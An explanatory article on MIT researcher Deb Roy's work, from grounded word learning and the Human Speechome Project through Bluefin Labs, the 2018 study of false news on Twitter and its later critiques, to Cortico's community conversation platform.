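# Deb Roy: his career and his views on language, media and AI

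## Who is Deb Roy, and how did he try to teach machines the meaning of words?

Deb Roy is a Canadian computer scientist who works on language, media and artificial intelligence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He grew up in Winnipeg and spent long stretches of his childhood in Calcutta. He earned a degree in computer engineering at the University of Waterloo and a doctorate at MIT in 1999. He joined the MIT faculty in 2000 and led the Media Lab's Cognitive Machines group. In 2008 he co-founded Bluefin Labs, a media analytics company. Twitter bought it in 2013, and Roy was Twitter's chief media scientist until 2017. He was executive director of the Media Lab from 2019 to 2021 and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School in 2021–22. He now directs a research centre at MIT and is the unpaid chief executive of Cortico, a nonprofit he co-founded, according to the MIT Center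 for Constructive Communication's *Professor Deb Roy*.

### Words defined only by other words

Roy's early research began with a complaint about how programs in the 1990s handled meaning. They stored it as networks of word-like symbols, in which "red" pointed to "colour", and "colour" pointed back to "red", "blue" and "green". A program could follow these links for ever without reaching anything that would help it pick out a red cup. In his 2009 keynote lecture, *New Horizons in the Study of Child Language Acquisition*, Roy described these systems as "hopelessly trapped in circular definitions".

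His remedy was language grounding, which means linking words to what a learner sees, hears and does rather than defining them only through other words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had already written about "the symbol grounding problem" in 1990, but Roy wanted to build a working machine. Roy (2003), in *Grounded Spoken Language Acquisition*, argued that nobody can grasp "red", "heavy" or "above" without some experience of the physical world. Speech systems of the time had none. Engineers trained them on recordings, along with transcripts and labels that people had written, and the labels had meaning only to people. Roy granted that this worked well enough for dictation and telephone services, but he expected grounding to let a machine learn without hand-made labels, as infants do, and use its surroundings to work out what an unclear phrase referred to.

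On this view, a machine's senses limit its vocabulary. Young children don't pick up a word for infrared light because they can't see it, and Roy concluded that a machine would need something like human abilities and limits to acquire human-like meanings. Blind children seem to be a counterexample, because they learn words about sight. In a paper, Roy and his colleague Alex Pentland replied that the learning method does not depend on vision and should work with other senses, though they had not tested this.

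### How CELL learned a word

Roy's doctoral thesis was about CELL (Cross-channel Early Lexical Learning), a program that takes in recorded speech to infants, without a transcript, and camera images of the one object in play at the time. Nobody tells the program where a word starts, which words matter or what kinds of object exist. In *Learning words from sights and sounds*, Roy and Pentland (2002) treated all of this as one problem, that of finding patterns that hold across the speech and the images.

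Fluent speech has no gaps like the spaces in print, so CELL must first find candidate words. A hundred times a second, a neural network estimates the probability of each of 40 English phonemes (the basic sounds of the language). Any stretch of speech that begins and ends on a phoneme boundary and contains a vowel may be a word. The network classified slightly under 60 per cent of instants correctly, so CELL compares two stretches using all the probabilities, not just the best guess. It builds a small statistical model of each stretch and computes how well that model accounts for the sound of the other.

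For the images, the program traces the object's outline. For every pair of points on the outline, it tallies the distance between the points against the angle between the edges. The tally stays the same when the object shifts, shrinks or rotates within the picture. The program represents each object with fifteen views.

CELL's short-term memory holds the five latest utterances, each with its object. When a stretch of sound recurs within those five while a similar shape is in view, a filter copies the sound and shape as a pair into long-term memory, and CELL discards the rest. The filter also lets through many useless pairs, because "the" is about as likely to recur beside a ball as "ball" is.

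A second filter does the sorting. It takes one stored pair as a reference and compares all the others with it. Let A equal 1 if another pair's sound lies within some chosen distance of the reference sound, and 0 if not. Let V do the same for shape. The mutual information between the two is

I(A; V) = Σₐ Σᵥ p(a, v) · log( p(a, v) / ( p(a) · p(v) ) )

where a and v are the values of A and V, each 0 or 1. Here p(a, v) is the share of pairs in long-term memory that have both values, and p(a) and p(v) are the shares that have each value taken by itself. The result is high when knowing whether the sound matches removes much of the doubt about whether the shape matches. It is zero when the two have nothing to do with each other.

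Here is a small example with invented counts, for a memory of 100 pairs and logarithms to base 2.

| Invented counts | "ball" paired with a ball | "yeah" paired with a ball |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and shape both match | 18 | 5 |
| Only the sound matches | 2 | 15 |
| Only the shape matches | 7 | 20 |
| Neither matches | 73 | 60 |
| Mutual information | 0.375 bits | 0 bits |

In both columns, 20 pairs match the sound and 25 match the shape. By chance, 5 pairs would match both, since 20 per cent of 25 is 5. "Yeah" has exactly 5 such pairs, so every logarithm in the formula is log 1, which is zero. "Ball" has 18. Its first term is 0.18 × log₂(0.18 / 0.05), or about 0.33, and the other three bring the total to 0.375.

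CELL repeats the calculation for many settings of the two distances and keeps the setting with the highest score. If that score passes a threshold the researchers set by hand, CELL adds the pair to its lexicon and deletes near-duplicates. In the real recordings, pairing "dog" with a toy dog produced a sharp peak in the score, while pairing "yeah" with a toy scored low at every setting.

### The test on six infants' playtime

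Roy had already taught a robot some words by show-and-tell. He gave that result little weight because he had designed the robot and knew how to talk to it, and anyone else who tried would need his coaching. Parents' speech to their own babies was a harder and fairer test.

Six caregivers, all native speakers of Canadian English, played with their infants in six sessions over two days. The infants were eight to eleven months old and could not yet say single words. The caregivers took 42 objects from a box one at a time, six each of balls, shoes, keys, toy dogs, toy horses, toy cars and toy trucks. Nobody asked them to teach anything. Roy's *Integration of Speech and Vision Using Mutual Information* reports that they produced about 7,600 utterances and 37,000 words. Only about one word in 13 referred directly to an object, and the rest was talk like "Look at it go!"

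The researchers ran CELL separately on each caregiver's speech and judged the 15 highest-scoring entries by hand. For comparison, they ran a version that ignored the images and kept the sounds that recurred most often.

| Measure | What counted as correct | CELL | Sound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | The entry starts and ends exactly at word boundaries | 28% | 7% |
| Word discovery | The entry is one English word, give or take an article, an ending or a slip in the first or last consonant | 72% | 31% |
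| Meaning | The entry passes word discovery and its shape fits the word | 57% | 13% |

The widest gap is the least informative, because the sound-only version had no way to choose a meaning. It took whatever object had been present, so its 13 per cent was to be expected, as Roy noted in 2003. The main finding is in the word-discovery row. Adding visual input helped the system find words in speech, more than doubling the share of entries that were words at all.

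Accuracy on meaning ranged from 25 to 84 per cent across the six caregivers, and for one of them, sound alone gave better segmentation than CELL. The scoring was also generous in places ("fire" with a fire truck counted as correct), and entries further down the list were worse. The sound-only method found "go", "yes", "no" and "baby", plausible first words that CELL missed. Roy and Pentland took this to mean that infants may use both methods at once.

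They acknowledged how much they had simplified. The images came from a camera on a robot arm, which photographed each toy against a plain background, rather than from the playroom. CELL never had to work out which of several things a parent meant. It treated every utterance as if the infant were looking at the toy, which was often untrue and probably made the task harder. Its phoneme network had learned from transcribed recordings of adults, so only the word learning used untranscribed speech. By 2009 Roy was claiming only that this was a workable strategy for learning words, and he said it was an open question whether children use it.

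### Toco and Ripley

Roy's robot during his student years was called Toco, according to Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* (2008). The version that ran CELL had feathers, a moving beak and a camera in its right eye. A person would put down a cup and say "Here's my coffee cup", and the robot would repeat the sounds it had recovered. Later it could name objects or look at the one a speaker asked for. It also learned from 100 utterances about eight objects that English colour words come before shape words. It could then call an apple a "red ball" without having seen an apple or heard that phrase before.

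Toco also had a flaw that more training could not fix. It represented "ball" and "round" in the same way, as a category of outline, so it could never learn that one names an object and the other a property. Words such as "no", "that" and "uh-oh" don't correspond to any outline. Roy's group turned to models of meaning that included action and its expected results.

Ripley, a later robot in the Cognitive Machines group, could look at objects on a small table and pick them up with a mechanical mouth, according to Connecticut Public's *The Inner World of Ripley the Robot* (2006). It kept a record of where each object was, what colour it was, and whether it was hard or soft, heavy or light. When Kai-Yuh Hsiao, a graduate student, sat across the table and asked for "the one on my left", Ripley recomputed the scene from his side and handed over the right object. Roy called this a rudimentary version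 of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or wants, but said that Ripley did not have the real thing. He had begun to describe words as the tip of an iceberg, with most of communication lying in what two people already share.

### A house full of microphones

CELL's data also bothered Roy, because the recordings came from a laboratory, where parents behave differently, and covered only a couple of days per child. So before the birth of his first child, he and his wife Rupal Patel, a professor of speech-language pathology, had their home wired for recording. In *The Human Speechome Project* (2006), Roy, Patel and colleagues described their plan to record nearly everything one child sees and hears from birth to three, build a model that learns from the recordings, and compare what it learns with what the child learns. If a machine could acquire some part of language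 without having it built in, that would be evidence that the child's surroundings supply it. The project's name joins "speech" and "home" and echoes the Human Genome Project.

The ceilings held eleven fisheye cameras and fourteen microphones. MIT News forecast some 400,000 hours of recordings, but the final total was about 230,000, with 90,000 of video and 140,000 of audio. These totals count each camera and microphone separately, so one hour in the house could produce many hours of recordings. The analysis concentrated on the period when the boy was 9 to 24 months old. Recordings from that period cover 4,260 hours of actual time, which Roy put at 70 to 80 per cent of the boy's waking hours.

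Nobody could analyse the recordings by hand, and automatic speech recognition got well over 75 per cent of the words wrong in early tests. The group instead wrote a tool that found the speech, cut it into short pieces and gave these to human typists, who worked four to six times faster than with other methods.

Roy showed the project to a general audience in a 2011 TED talk, "The Birth of a Word". Its best-known passage compresses six months into 40 seconds as the boy's "gaga" turns into "water". *Wag the Dog*, an essay on digital literacy, discusses this passage. Bluefin's work on television also drew on the methods behind the talk.

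### Which words came first

The main scientific result did not come until 2015, when *Predicting the birth of a spoken word* (Roy, Frank and colleagues) used about 8 million transcribed words to explain when the boy first said each of 679 words. The first author is Brandon Roy, a member of the group, and Deb Roy is the last. The study was a statistical analysis, not the learning machine that the 2006 plan described.

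Earlier work had mostly looked at how often a child hears a word. The team added three measures of how distinctive a word's setting is: where in the house people moved about while someone said it, at what hour, and amid which topics of conversation. The psychologist Jerome Bruner had proposed that children learn words inside familiar routines such as meals and peek-a-boo, and these measures were a way to put numbers on that. For each word the team compared the spread of its uses, p, with the spread of all the adults' speech, q:

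D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log( pᵢ / qᵢ )

This measure is zero for a word used wherever and whenever people talk, and rises as the word's use becomes more limited to particular places and times. "With" scores low and "kick" scores high. Rare words get inflated scores, so the team subtracted the part predicted by a word's frequency alone. They counted only adult speech from before the boy first used the word.

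Words used in more distinctive contexts came earlier. The correlation with age at first use was −0.40 for place, −0.34 for time of day and −0.28 for topic, compared with −0.18 for frequency (a negative correlation means that a higher score goes with an earlier first use). Place alone accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in timing (the square of its correlation), and frequency for about 3 per cent. Context was clearly the better predictor, though most of the variation remains unexplained. Frequency still mattered for nouns but had essentially no effect for verbs and adjectives, while all three context measures still mattered for those words. The pattern also held after a check for whether distinctive words are merely easier to picture.

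### One child, one home

These findings all come from one boy, whose parents are both professors. Roy and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by comparing words rather than children, so the child and household stayed constant while the words varied. The boy's vocabulary was also unremarkable, as he would have scored near the 50th percentile on a standard checklist. But the researchers did not claim to have shown a cause, and they called for larger samples and experiments. Steven Pinker, the Harvard linguist, told Scientific American that results from a few closely observed children had held up well in larger groups, at least on basic questions where normal children differ little.

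Early in the project, Roy reported that caregivers seemed to adjust their speech closely to what the boy was learning, and a later study supports this. *Tailoring the Input to Children's Needs*, a study of children with normal hearing and children with cochlear implants, found that parents' sentences containing a given word get shorter as the child comes close to saying it, then lengthen again. The place-and-time result also needs to be tested with other families, which is hard to arrange because few would agree to have eleven cameras in their home.

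Privacy was the other objection, and the project dealt with it mostly through controls in the house. Wall panels switched recording off room by room, and shutters closed over the idle cameras. An "oops" button permanently deleted past minutes of recording, and the family pressed it 109 times in the first six months. Overnight guests got a consent form. Transcribers received the audio as scattered snippets so they could not easily piece together the household's life. An MIT ethics committee approved the study, and regular members of the household gave written consent, though the boy could not. The team has released only summary data about individual words, which protects him but prevents outsiders from checking the work against the recordings.

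### Grounded word learning since then

CELL is now of historical interest. The general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 process photographs as well as text, and they easily avoid the confusion between "ball" and "round" that stopped Toco. Their training uses an idea similar to the central one in CELL, treating pictures and words as rough labels for each other, but with more data than any child encounters. Roy came to think that grounding had also left out a speaker who can take responsibility for the words.

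Researchers are still studying the question about children. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that a small child wore on his head, together with transcripts of what people said around him. On a four-picture test, it matched words to objects about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The study was close to the original plan for Speechome, but it needed only a tiny fraction as much recording. Because it started from written transcripts, the network also didn't have to find the words in the sound, which was the problem CELL had tackled first.

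## What did Roy learn from television, Twitter and false news?

### From baseball to Bluefin Labs

Michael Fleischman, one of Roy's doctoral students, planned to use the Human Speechome recordings to teach language to a computer, but realised he would have to wait for Roy's son to grow up. He found a substitute while watching a Boston Red Sox game. Televised baseball shows the same few events repeatedly while a commentator describes them. Fleischman wrote software that learned from the broadcasts roughly as CELL had learned from toys. If the words "home run" were often spoken while the camera swept across the stadium, the program could learn to pick out a real home run, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Social-Media Decoder* (2011).

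In 2008 the two men won a $100,000 small-business grant from the US National Science Foundation and founded Bluefin Labs, named after the sushi restaurant where they had made their plans. Their first customer was the National Football League. Its website let fans replay old games, and Bluefin put public social media comments beside each play. The football comments had regular gaps, which turned out to be the advertisement breaks. People were commenting on the advertisements too, and advertisers had large research budgets.

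By October 2011 Bluefin was recording 200 television networks. To match comments to programmes, it searched for the names of shows, characters and actors from programme guides, along with words from the closed captions. Nobody publishes a timetable of advertisements, so Bluefin made its own. Software detected the start of a commercial break and compared each advertisement with digital "fingerprints" of earlier ones, and staff identified any that were new. The system also limited its search to comments posted within three hours of a broadcast it was tracking, and picked out about 1.4 million of the more than 10 million public comments made about television each day. About 90 per cent of those it picked out were tweets.

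Bluefin linked written comments to television broadcasts, much as CELL had linked spoken words to toys. Roy told MIT News that this was "grounding language in the real world at scale". The grounding was looser than CELL's, though, because Bluefin began with written text and a list of names. Its software mainly identified what a comment was about, then tried to determine whether the writer was pleased or annoyed.

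### What Bluefin sold

Bluefin sold software subscriptions and custom analysis. One of its two main measures, "response level", used a ten-point logarithmic scale to rate how many people were commenting on a show or advertisement. The other, "response share", was the show's percentage of all comments about television at that hour. In 2011 Bluefin had 15 clients, including Pepsi, CBS and Comcast.

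Ordinary counts of social media found 7 per cent more talk about Diet Pepsi during an advertising campaign for the drink. Bluefin knew that the advertisement had run 746 times on 260 shows, so it looked only at the 1.8 million people who had commented on those shows, and found that their mentions of the drink rose by 19 per cent. This was not an experiment, and Bluefin could not tell which of these people had seen the advertisement or what they would have written without it. Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, found that one advertisement drew eight times as much response on one show as on another with similar ratings and a similar audience. Nobody could explain the difference, and the company did not know whether the people commenting had bought anything.

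Social media users were also a poor sample of the public. David Poltrack, who had run research at CBS for decades, told MIT Technology Review that the network's surveys were better for a one-time measurement. He valued Bluefin because, unlike surveys, it gave him a continuous reading, episode by episode.

Twitter bought Bluefin Labs in February 2013 for a reported $100 million. Xconomy's *Twitter’s Purchase of Crashlytics & Bluefin Labs* describes that figure as the total value of the deal, including stock options and payments that could stretch over four years. Twitter said in *Welcome Bluefin Labs* (2013) that it wanted help building advertising products that linked Twitter with television. It honoured Bluefin's existing contracts but stopped selling the product to anyone else.

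### Working for Twitter while studying it

Roy became Twitter's chief media scientist and kept his post at MIT. He and most of Bluefin's former staff continued developing the matching technology, now for Twitter's advertisers and users. In October 2014 he became head of the Laboratory for Social Machines, a new group at the MIT Media Lab. Twitter promised the group $10 million over five years, the live stream of public tweets, and the archive of every tweet back to the first, as MIT News' *MIT launches Laboratory for Social Machines with major Twitter investment* reported.

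The lab was supposed to build tools to help people and institutions discuss public problems and act on them. One of its studies was about Jun, a small town in southern Spain whose government used Twitter to deal with residents and brought their tweets into live-streamed council meetings.

The announcement promised the lab "complete operational and academic independence" and said it would study other media as well as Twitter. But the lab's head worked for Twitter, which funded the lab and controlled the data. The Media Lab later drew up guidelines to separate its interests from Twitter's, but the lab did not publish its data-sharing agreements, according to Data Collaboratives' *MIT Laboratory for Social Machines*. Outsiders therefore had little way to check whether the lab was independent.

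### The election map of 2016

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the lab's Electome project tracked what Twitter users said about the election, and the lab worked with news organisations including The Washington Post. Afterwards, the researchers mapped the social networks of people who had discussed election issues. VICE News published the result that December in *Journalists and Trump voters live in separate online bubbles, MIT analysis shows* (2016).

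Donald Trump's supporters formed an unusually closed group with few connections to Hillary Clinton's supporters or the mainstream media, according to a passage reprinted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*. Clinton's supporters were more scattered, and their networks often overlapped with those of journalists. Eugene Yi, a data scientist at Roy's lab, said in VICE News' *How truth lost its meaning in Trump's America* that among journalists and the people they followed, "no one is really listening or plugged in" to the Trump network.

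A map like this records connections on one platform, among people who chose to talk about politics there. It can't show why the groups separated, or what a reporter learned from polls, interviews and travel. But Roy told the MIT Alumni Association that the fragmentation was alarming, especially because it included journalists, whom the public relies on to explain people outside its own circles. That worry later influenced his work with Cortico.

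### How the false-news study worked

The lab's best-known research grew out of rumours about the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. Soroush Vosoughi, then a doctoral student, and Roy built a system called Rumor Gauge to predict whether a rumour was true, based on its content, the people spreading it and how it spread. They then worked with Sinan Aral, a professor at MIT's business school, to study whether true and false stories in general spread differently.

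Vosoughi, Roy and Aral published *The spread of true and false news online* in *Science* in March 2018. They analysed about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, in which some 3 million people tweeted or retweeted more than 4.5 million times. A cascade is one original tweet and the chain of retweets that follows from it. The paper's abstract calls the 126,000 cascades "stories", but if ten people independently tweeted the same claim, the researchers counted ten cascades, so there were fewer separate claims than cascades. "News" meant any factual claim made on Twitter, whether or not it came from a news organisation.

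The team relied on six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, to decide what was true. The organisations' verdicts agreed 95 to 98 per cent of the time. The team searched Twitter for English-language replies that linked to one of these sites, found the tweet each reply answered, and collected all of its retweets. They labelled each cascade of retweets true, false or mixed according to the fact-checkers' verdict.

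They then measured each cascade's size (how many users took part), its depth (the longest chain of retweets) and its breadth (the most users at any one depth). They also calculated its structural virality, which is low when most people retweet a single popular account and high when the post passes from person to person.

### Farther, faster and deeper

False news spread more than true news on every measure and in every subject category. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and about 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten retweets. No true cascade went deeper than ten, but a few false ones went past 19. Politics was the largest category, with about 45,000 cascades, and false political news spread the most widely.

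Popular accounts did not explain the gap. The people who spread false news had fewer followers, followed fewer people, tweeted less often and had joined Twitter more recently. After the team controlled for such features of the original account, users were still 70 per cent more likely to retweet a falsehood than a truth.

Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that people, not bots, were mainly responsible for the difference in how true and false news spread. They ran the analysis without the accounts that a detection program classed as automated, then with them. Bots sped up true and false news by about the same amount, so the gap remained. A second detection program gave the same result. The researchers recommended labels and incentives that might change what people share.

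They suggested that novelty was the explanation. For about 5,000 users, they compared the rumours each person retweeted with a sample of tweets that person could have seen in the previous 60 days. They used a statistical model to describe every tweet as a mixture of 200 topics, then measured how much each rumour's mixture differed from those of the earlier tweets. One of the three measures was the formula that the Speechome researchers had used to score how distinctive a word's setting was. False rumours differed more from the earlier tweets than true ones did.

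Users also seemed to notice that false rumours were more novel. Replies to false rumours contained more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones contained more words expressing sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. Most of these differences were small. On a scale where 0 means that two distributions are identical and 1 means that they do not overlap, the difference was 0.205 for surprise, 0.102 for disgust and 0.061 or less for the other emotions. The researchers did not claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets.

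### Which stories got into the sample?

A cascade entered the main sample only if a fact-checker had investigated the claim and somebody had replied with a link to the verdict. Most ordinary true news is never fact-checked, because nobody doubts it. The comparison is therefore only between true and false claims that had been disputed.

The team anticipated part of this objection and had three undergraduates check a further 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined. The three agreed on 90 per cent, and false rumours again spread further and faster than true ones. The fact-checkers' choices are therefore less likely to have produced the result. But a rumour-detection program had picked out these cascades, so this sample also left out most everyday news.

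Studies that chose posts in other ways have found the opposite. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, studied 15,256 tweets that ordinary users had chosen to check in Twitter's Birdwatch programme, later renamed Community Notes. The misleading tweets got about 37 per cent fewer retweets than the others. Only 872 of the tweets were labelled "not misleading", so the comparison group was small and perhaps unusual. Users also tended to check posts from accounts with many followers, whereas professional fact-checkers more often examined claims from less influential people. This difference cannot fully explain the result, since *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found the same pattern after allowing for the influence of each post's author. The 2018 result therefore holds for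 the rumours it sampled, but it does not establish a rule for all true and false posts.

### Does false news spread in a different way?

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, raised a different problem. Large cascades are usually deeper and broader than small ones, whatever they are about. If false stories simply have larger cascades, the findings on depth and breadth will largely repeat the finding on size.

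A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that each copy of a post leads on average to R further retweets, where R is less than 1. The expected size of the cascade, counting the original post, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

and the expected number of retweets at the tenth step is R¹⁰. If R is 0.5, the average cascade contains two posts, and there are about 0.001 retweets at the tenth step. If R is 0.8, the average cascade contains five posts, and there are about 0.107 retweets at the tenth step, or 110 times as many. The second story needs no special way of spreading to get so much deeper. People are just more likely to pass it on.

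Juul and Ugander therefore compared true and false cascades of the same size, and the differences in their shape disappeared. A false story that reached 100 people had spread in much the same pattern as a true story that reached as many. Johan Ugander explained in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that false stories were still more likely to reach 100 people, and he called them more "infectious".

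The results of their matching are consistent with the claim that false news reaches more people and the finding that people are more likely to retweet it. But they contradict the idea that false news has its own pattern of spread, which a platform could look for. Flagging long chains of retweets or limiting accounts with many followers would slow true stories as well. Ugander preferred to make people less likely to share false stories, for example by prompting them to think about accuracy first. Roy and his co-authors had recommended something similar.

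The matching may not remove every difference in how people share true and false rumours. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) looked at individual retweets instead of whole cascades and found differences between the two that remained after controlling for cascade size.

### How certain are the chains?

Twitter's data link every retweet to the original poster. If Ann posts a tweet, Ben retweets it, and Carla sees Ben's retweet and shares it too, the data link Carla's retweet to Ann. Researchers must infer that it came through Ben from the timing and from who follows whom.

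DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, tested how much this guesswork matters, using data from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral. They set aside 84,221 cascades that had no retweets, about two-thirds of the original 126,000, and rebuilt more than 40,000 of the rest under different assumptions about whose copy each person had seen. For cascades of more than about 100 users, two methods typically agreed on fewer than a fifth of the links. Depth, breadth and structural virality all changed with the method.

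DeVerna and colleagues' results affect how much confidence each finding of the 2018 study deserves, though they did not retest whether false news spreads more than true news or claim that their method was more accurate than the original. The claim that truth took 20 times as long to get ten retweets deep depends on the inferred chains, while the number of people in a cascade and the time it takes to reach 1,500 of them do not. Like Juul and Ugander's work, this makes reach the safest part of the study.

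### Newer evidence, and the part played by ranking

Later research has looked at what happens to a story over time and what the platform contributes. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter*, examined about 2 million tweets on 123 stories and found that both falsehood and ambiguity affect whether a story reappears. In *MOSAIC* (2025), a simulation in which language models played the users, false news did not spread more than factual news. The researchers thought the models' safety training might be one reason. We can learn little about people from this result, but it shows that simulated users are a poor stand-in for them on this question.

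The 2018 study did not test how Twitter's ranking of posts affected their spread. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt the ranking system from code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2023. The system predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5.

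A hypothetical post with a 2 per cent chance of a reply, a 10 per cent chance of a retweet and a 30 per cent chance of a like scores 0.27 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.52. Another, with chances of 3, 2 and 10 per cent, scores 0.405 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.475. The first post ranks higher because its greater chances of a retweet and a like make up for its lower chance of a reply. Li and Gao argue that this helps posts linking to unreliable sites. Replies made up 33 per cent of the reactions to such posts, compared with 46 per cent for posts linking to reliable sites.

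In the simulation, changing the weights barely narrowed the exposure gap and sometimes widened it. Holding back posts that were unlikely to draw enough replies and quotations worked better. These results come from a model, and the labels describe the reliability of the website, not the truth of the claim. Ranking also cannot explain most of what Roy and his colleagues observed, because their data start in 2006 and Twitter did not make its ranked feed the default for everyone until 2016.

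### Can researchers still get the data?

Other researchers can get some of the data, but few have had access comparable to the lab's, which covered every public tweet. Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023. Li and Gao had no access to X's internal logs and used an existing collection of posts about the 2024 election. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) obtained repost times from X, and its results support the idea that labels can slow false posts. But its researchers could collect the data needed to rebuild cascades for only some posts, and deleted reposts were missing.

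Anyone could apply for the 2018 data set, but only to check the study's results, and they had to agree not to pass it on. Any other use required a separate agreement with Twitter.

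## Why did Roy turn from analysing social media to hosting conversations?

By the end of 2016 Roy had decided that Twitter no longer worked as a way of listening to the public. His lab's election research had given little insight into why people voted as they did, and the loudest and most polarising users drowned out everyone else. He described what he did next in *The Internet Could Be So Good. Really.*, a 2023 essay for The Atlantic.

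Roy put most of the blame on advertising. Once social networks depended on it, they needed to hold people's attention for as long as possible, and emotionally provocative posts did that best. Most users learned that it was safest to say nothing. In a panel discussion that Harvard Gazette (2024) reported, he recalled being surprised by how unclear Twitter's staff were about the company's larger purpose. His 2018 study of false news did not test this explanation.

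### From a kiosk to a "digital hearth"

In 2017 members of Roy's team toured parts of the United States unlike their own, especially rural and conservative areas. They met small groups of community leaders and asked open questions about their hopes and worries. People were willing to talk as long as someone they trusted made the introduction.

The team then tried to get similar results with a machine. Its "listening box", a kiosk in a New York City public library, displayed a question, recorded the visitor's spoken answer and played back answers from other people. Visitors told far richer stories when a team member was there to listen.

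The next idea came from Kathy Cramer, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. She had spent years recording open-ended conversations among small groups in rural Wisconsin, and several more working out how the speakers saw the world. Roy's team switched from individuals to small groups with a facilitator. They built a "digital hearth", a device that recorded the group and let the facilitator play excerpts from earlier conversations, so that a group whose members all agreed could hear from someone who didn't. According to Cortico, Cramer co-founded its Local Voices Network, which used this approach and began in Madison.

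Roy conceded that some people, perhaps even a majority, use social media because of the chaos. But he argued that a civic network doesn't have to compete with TikTok, because it can be useful without being entertaining, as LinkedIn is, and that donations or public money could pay for it. His argument addresses funding better than demand. People put up with LinkedIn because it may get them a job, while an evening discussing the local schools offers no such personal reward.

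### Two organisations with one leader

Roy, Russell Stevens and Eugene Yi founded Cortico in 2016, while Roy was still at Twitter. In January 2021 MIT expanded the Laboratory for Social Machines into the MIT Center for Constructive Communication. At the time, Roy was executive director of the Media Lab, which houses the centre.

The centre does research and builds prototypes. Under a ten-year cooperation agreement with MIT, Cortico develops and runs the conversation platform and supports the organisations that use it. Roy leads both, so the centre's research on Cortico's methods is not independent.

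### Trust and the word "gold"

Roy's second Atlantic essay, *How to Tackle Truth Decay* (Roy, 2024), gave another reason for bringing people together. It started from a puzzle that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had raised half a century earlier. Most people use the word "gold" although they can't tell real gold from fake. They can do this because metallurgists know the difference and everyone else relies on them. Putnam called this a linguistic division of labour.

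The idea adds other people to Roy's early account of meaning. CELL could link "ball" to a shape in front of its camera, but most people cannot test whether a wedding ring is gold. To link the word "gold" to the metal, they rely on a chain of people they trust, ending with someone who can do the test.

Roy then considered what happens when that trust breaks down. If a community stops believing metallurgists, nobody its members trust can tell them whether a ring is gold. They conclude that the truth is unknowable, and in time they doubt that real and fake gold differ. Some turn to people outside the experts' network for answers. Roy thought the same could happen with vote counts or unemployment figures.

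Roy therefore doubted that fact-checking could solve the problem. People who distrust a news organisation will distrust its fact-checkers too, and generative AI has made false claims so easy to produce that nobody could check them all. The objection about distrust applies less to labels that ordinary users write, such as Community Notes.

Roy wanted experts to listen to their critics and to work with people whom communities already trust, such as barbers and teachers. He also wanted governments to invest in citizens' assemblies. A lottery picks a representative group, and experts brief its members on the facts. The members then weigh the competing values and look for recommendations that 70 to 80 per cent of them can support. Roy's main example was Ireland, where assemblies led to constitutional changes, including the legalisation of abortion. The Irish example doesn't establish that assemblies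 restore trust in experts among the millions of people who never attend one.

### How a conversation becomes a report

Here is an invented example of how Cortico's system works. A city wants to hear about its bus service, so a local organisation gathers a small group of people who consent to being recorded. The facilitator asks about personal experiences rather than opinions, because Roy's team believed stories did more to build mutual respect. One woman says she turned down an evening job because the last bus leaves at nine.

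The platform automatically transcribes the conversation and shares the audio and transcript with the participants, according to Cortico's *A new kind of community conversation*. The woman can therefore check the transcript against the recording of what she said.

The next step is sensemaking, which means finding the themes in many recorded conversations. A team that may include participants listens to the recordings and marks "highlights", the passages most worth sharing. The team then writes a list of themes, called a codebook, and uses it to tag the highlights. Cortico says anyone can do this work, with or without a degree.

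Cortico announced AI features for this stage in 2024. Its tagging tool suggests themes from the team's codebook, gives a reason for each suggestion and labels it as AI-generated, according to Cortico's *What does AI assisted sensemaking actually mean in practice*. For the woman's story, it might suggest "public transport". A team member could accept that, add "jobs" or reject it.

The results often go on a public website that Cortico calls a portal. Officials and residents can look through the themes and play the recordings behind them, so they can hear the woman tell her story.

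Dizikes (2026), in *Q&A*, reported for MIT News that the centre designs the process so that participants can check and override the software's output at each key step, and that a person is ultimately responsible for every public comment. In practice, the people who do the sensemaking decide on the tags, and someone who came for only one evening depends on them.

Human reviewers can also spot a wrong tag much more easily than a story that nobody highlighted. The tag appears beside the passage it describes, but to find a missed story someone would have to go back to the full recording. That takes time on a large project such as Global We, in which more than 20 people tagged nearly 3,000 highlights.

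Distortion is easier to detect when the original voices are kept than in a written AI summary, but misleading themes could still influence which recordings officials choose to play. In *AI-assisted sensemaking*, Kabbara, Phan and colleagues (2025), including Roy, tried a prototype with community partners in pilot case studies. A stronger test would give the same recordings to teams with and without AI suggestions, then ask the original speakers which set of themes was fairer.

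### Did officials listen?

The conversations reached officials during Madison's search for a new police chief. The project highlighted comments from 48 people in 31 conversations, and the concerns they shared became the basis for interview questions. Three of the six questions put to the four finalists came directly from the conversations, according to *Better democracy through technology*, an article about Roy's work.

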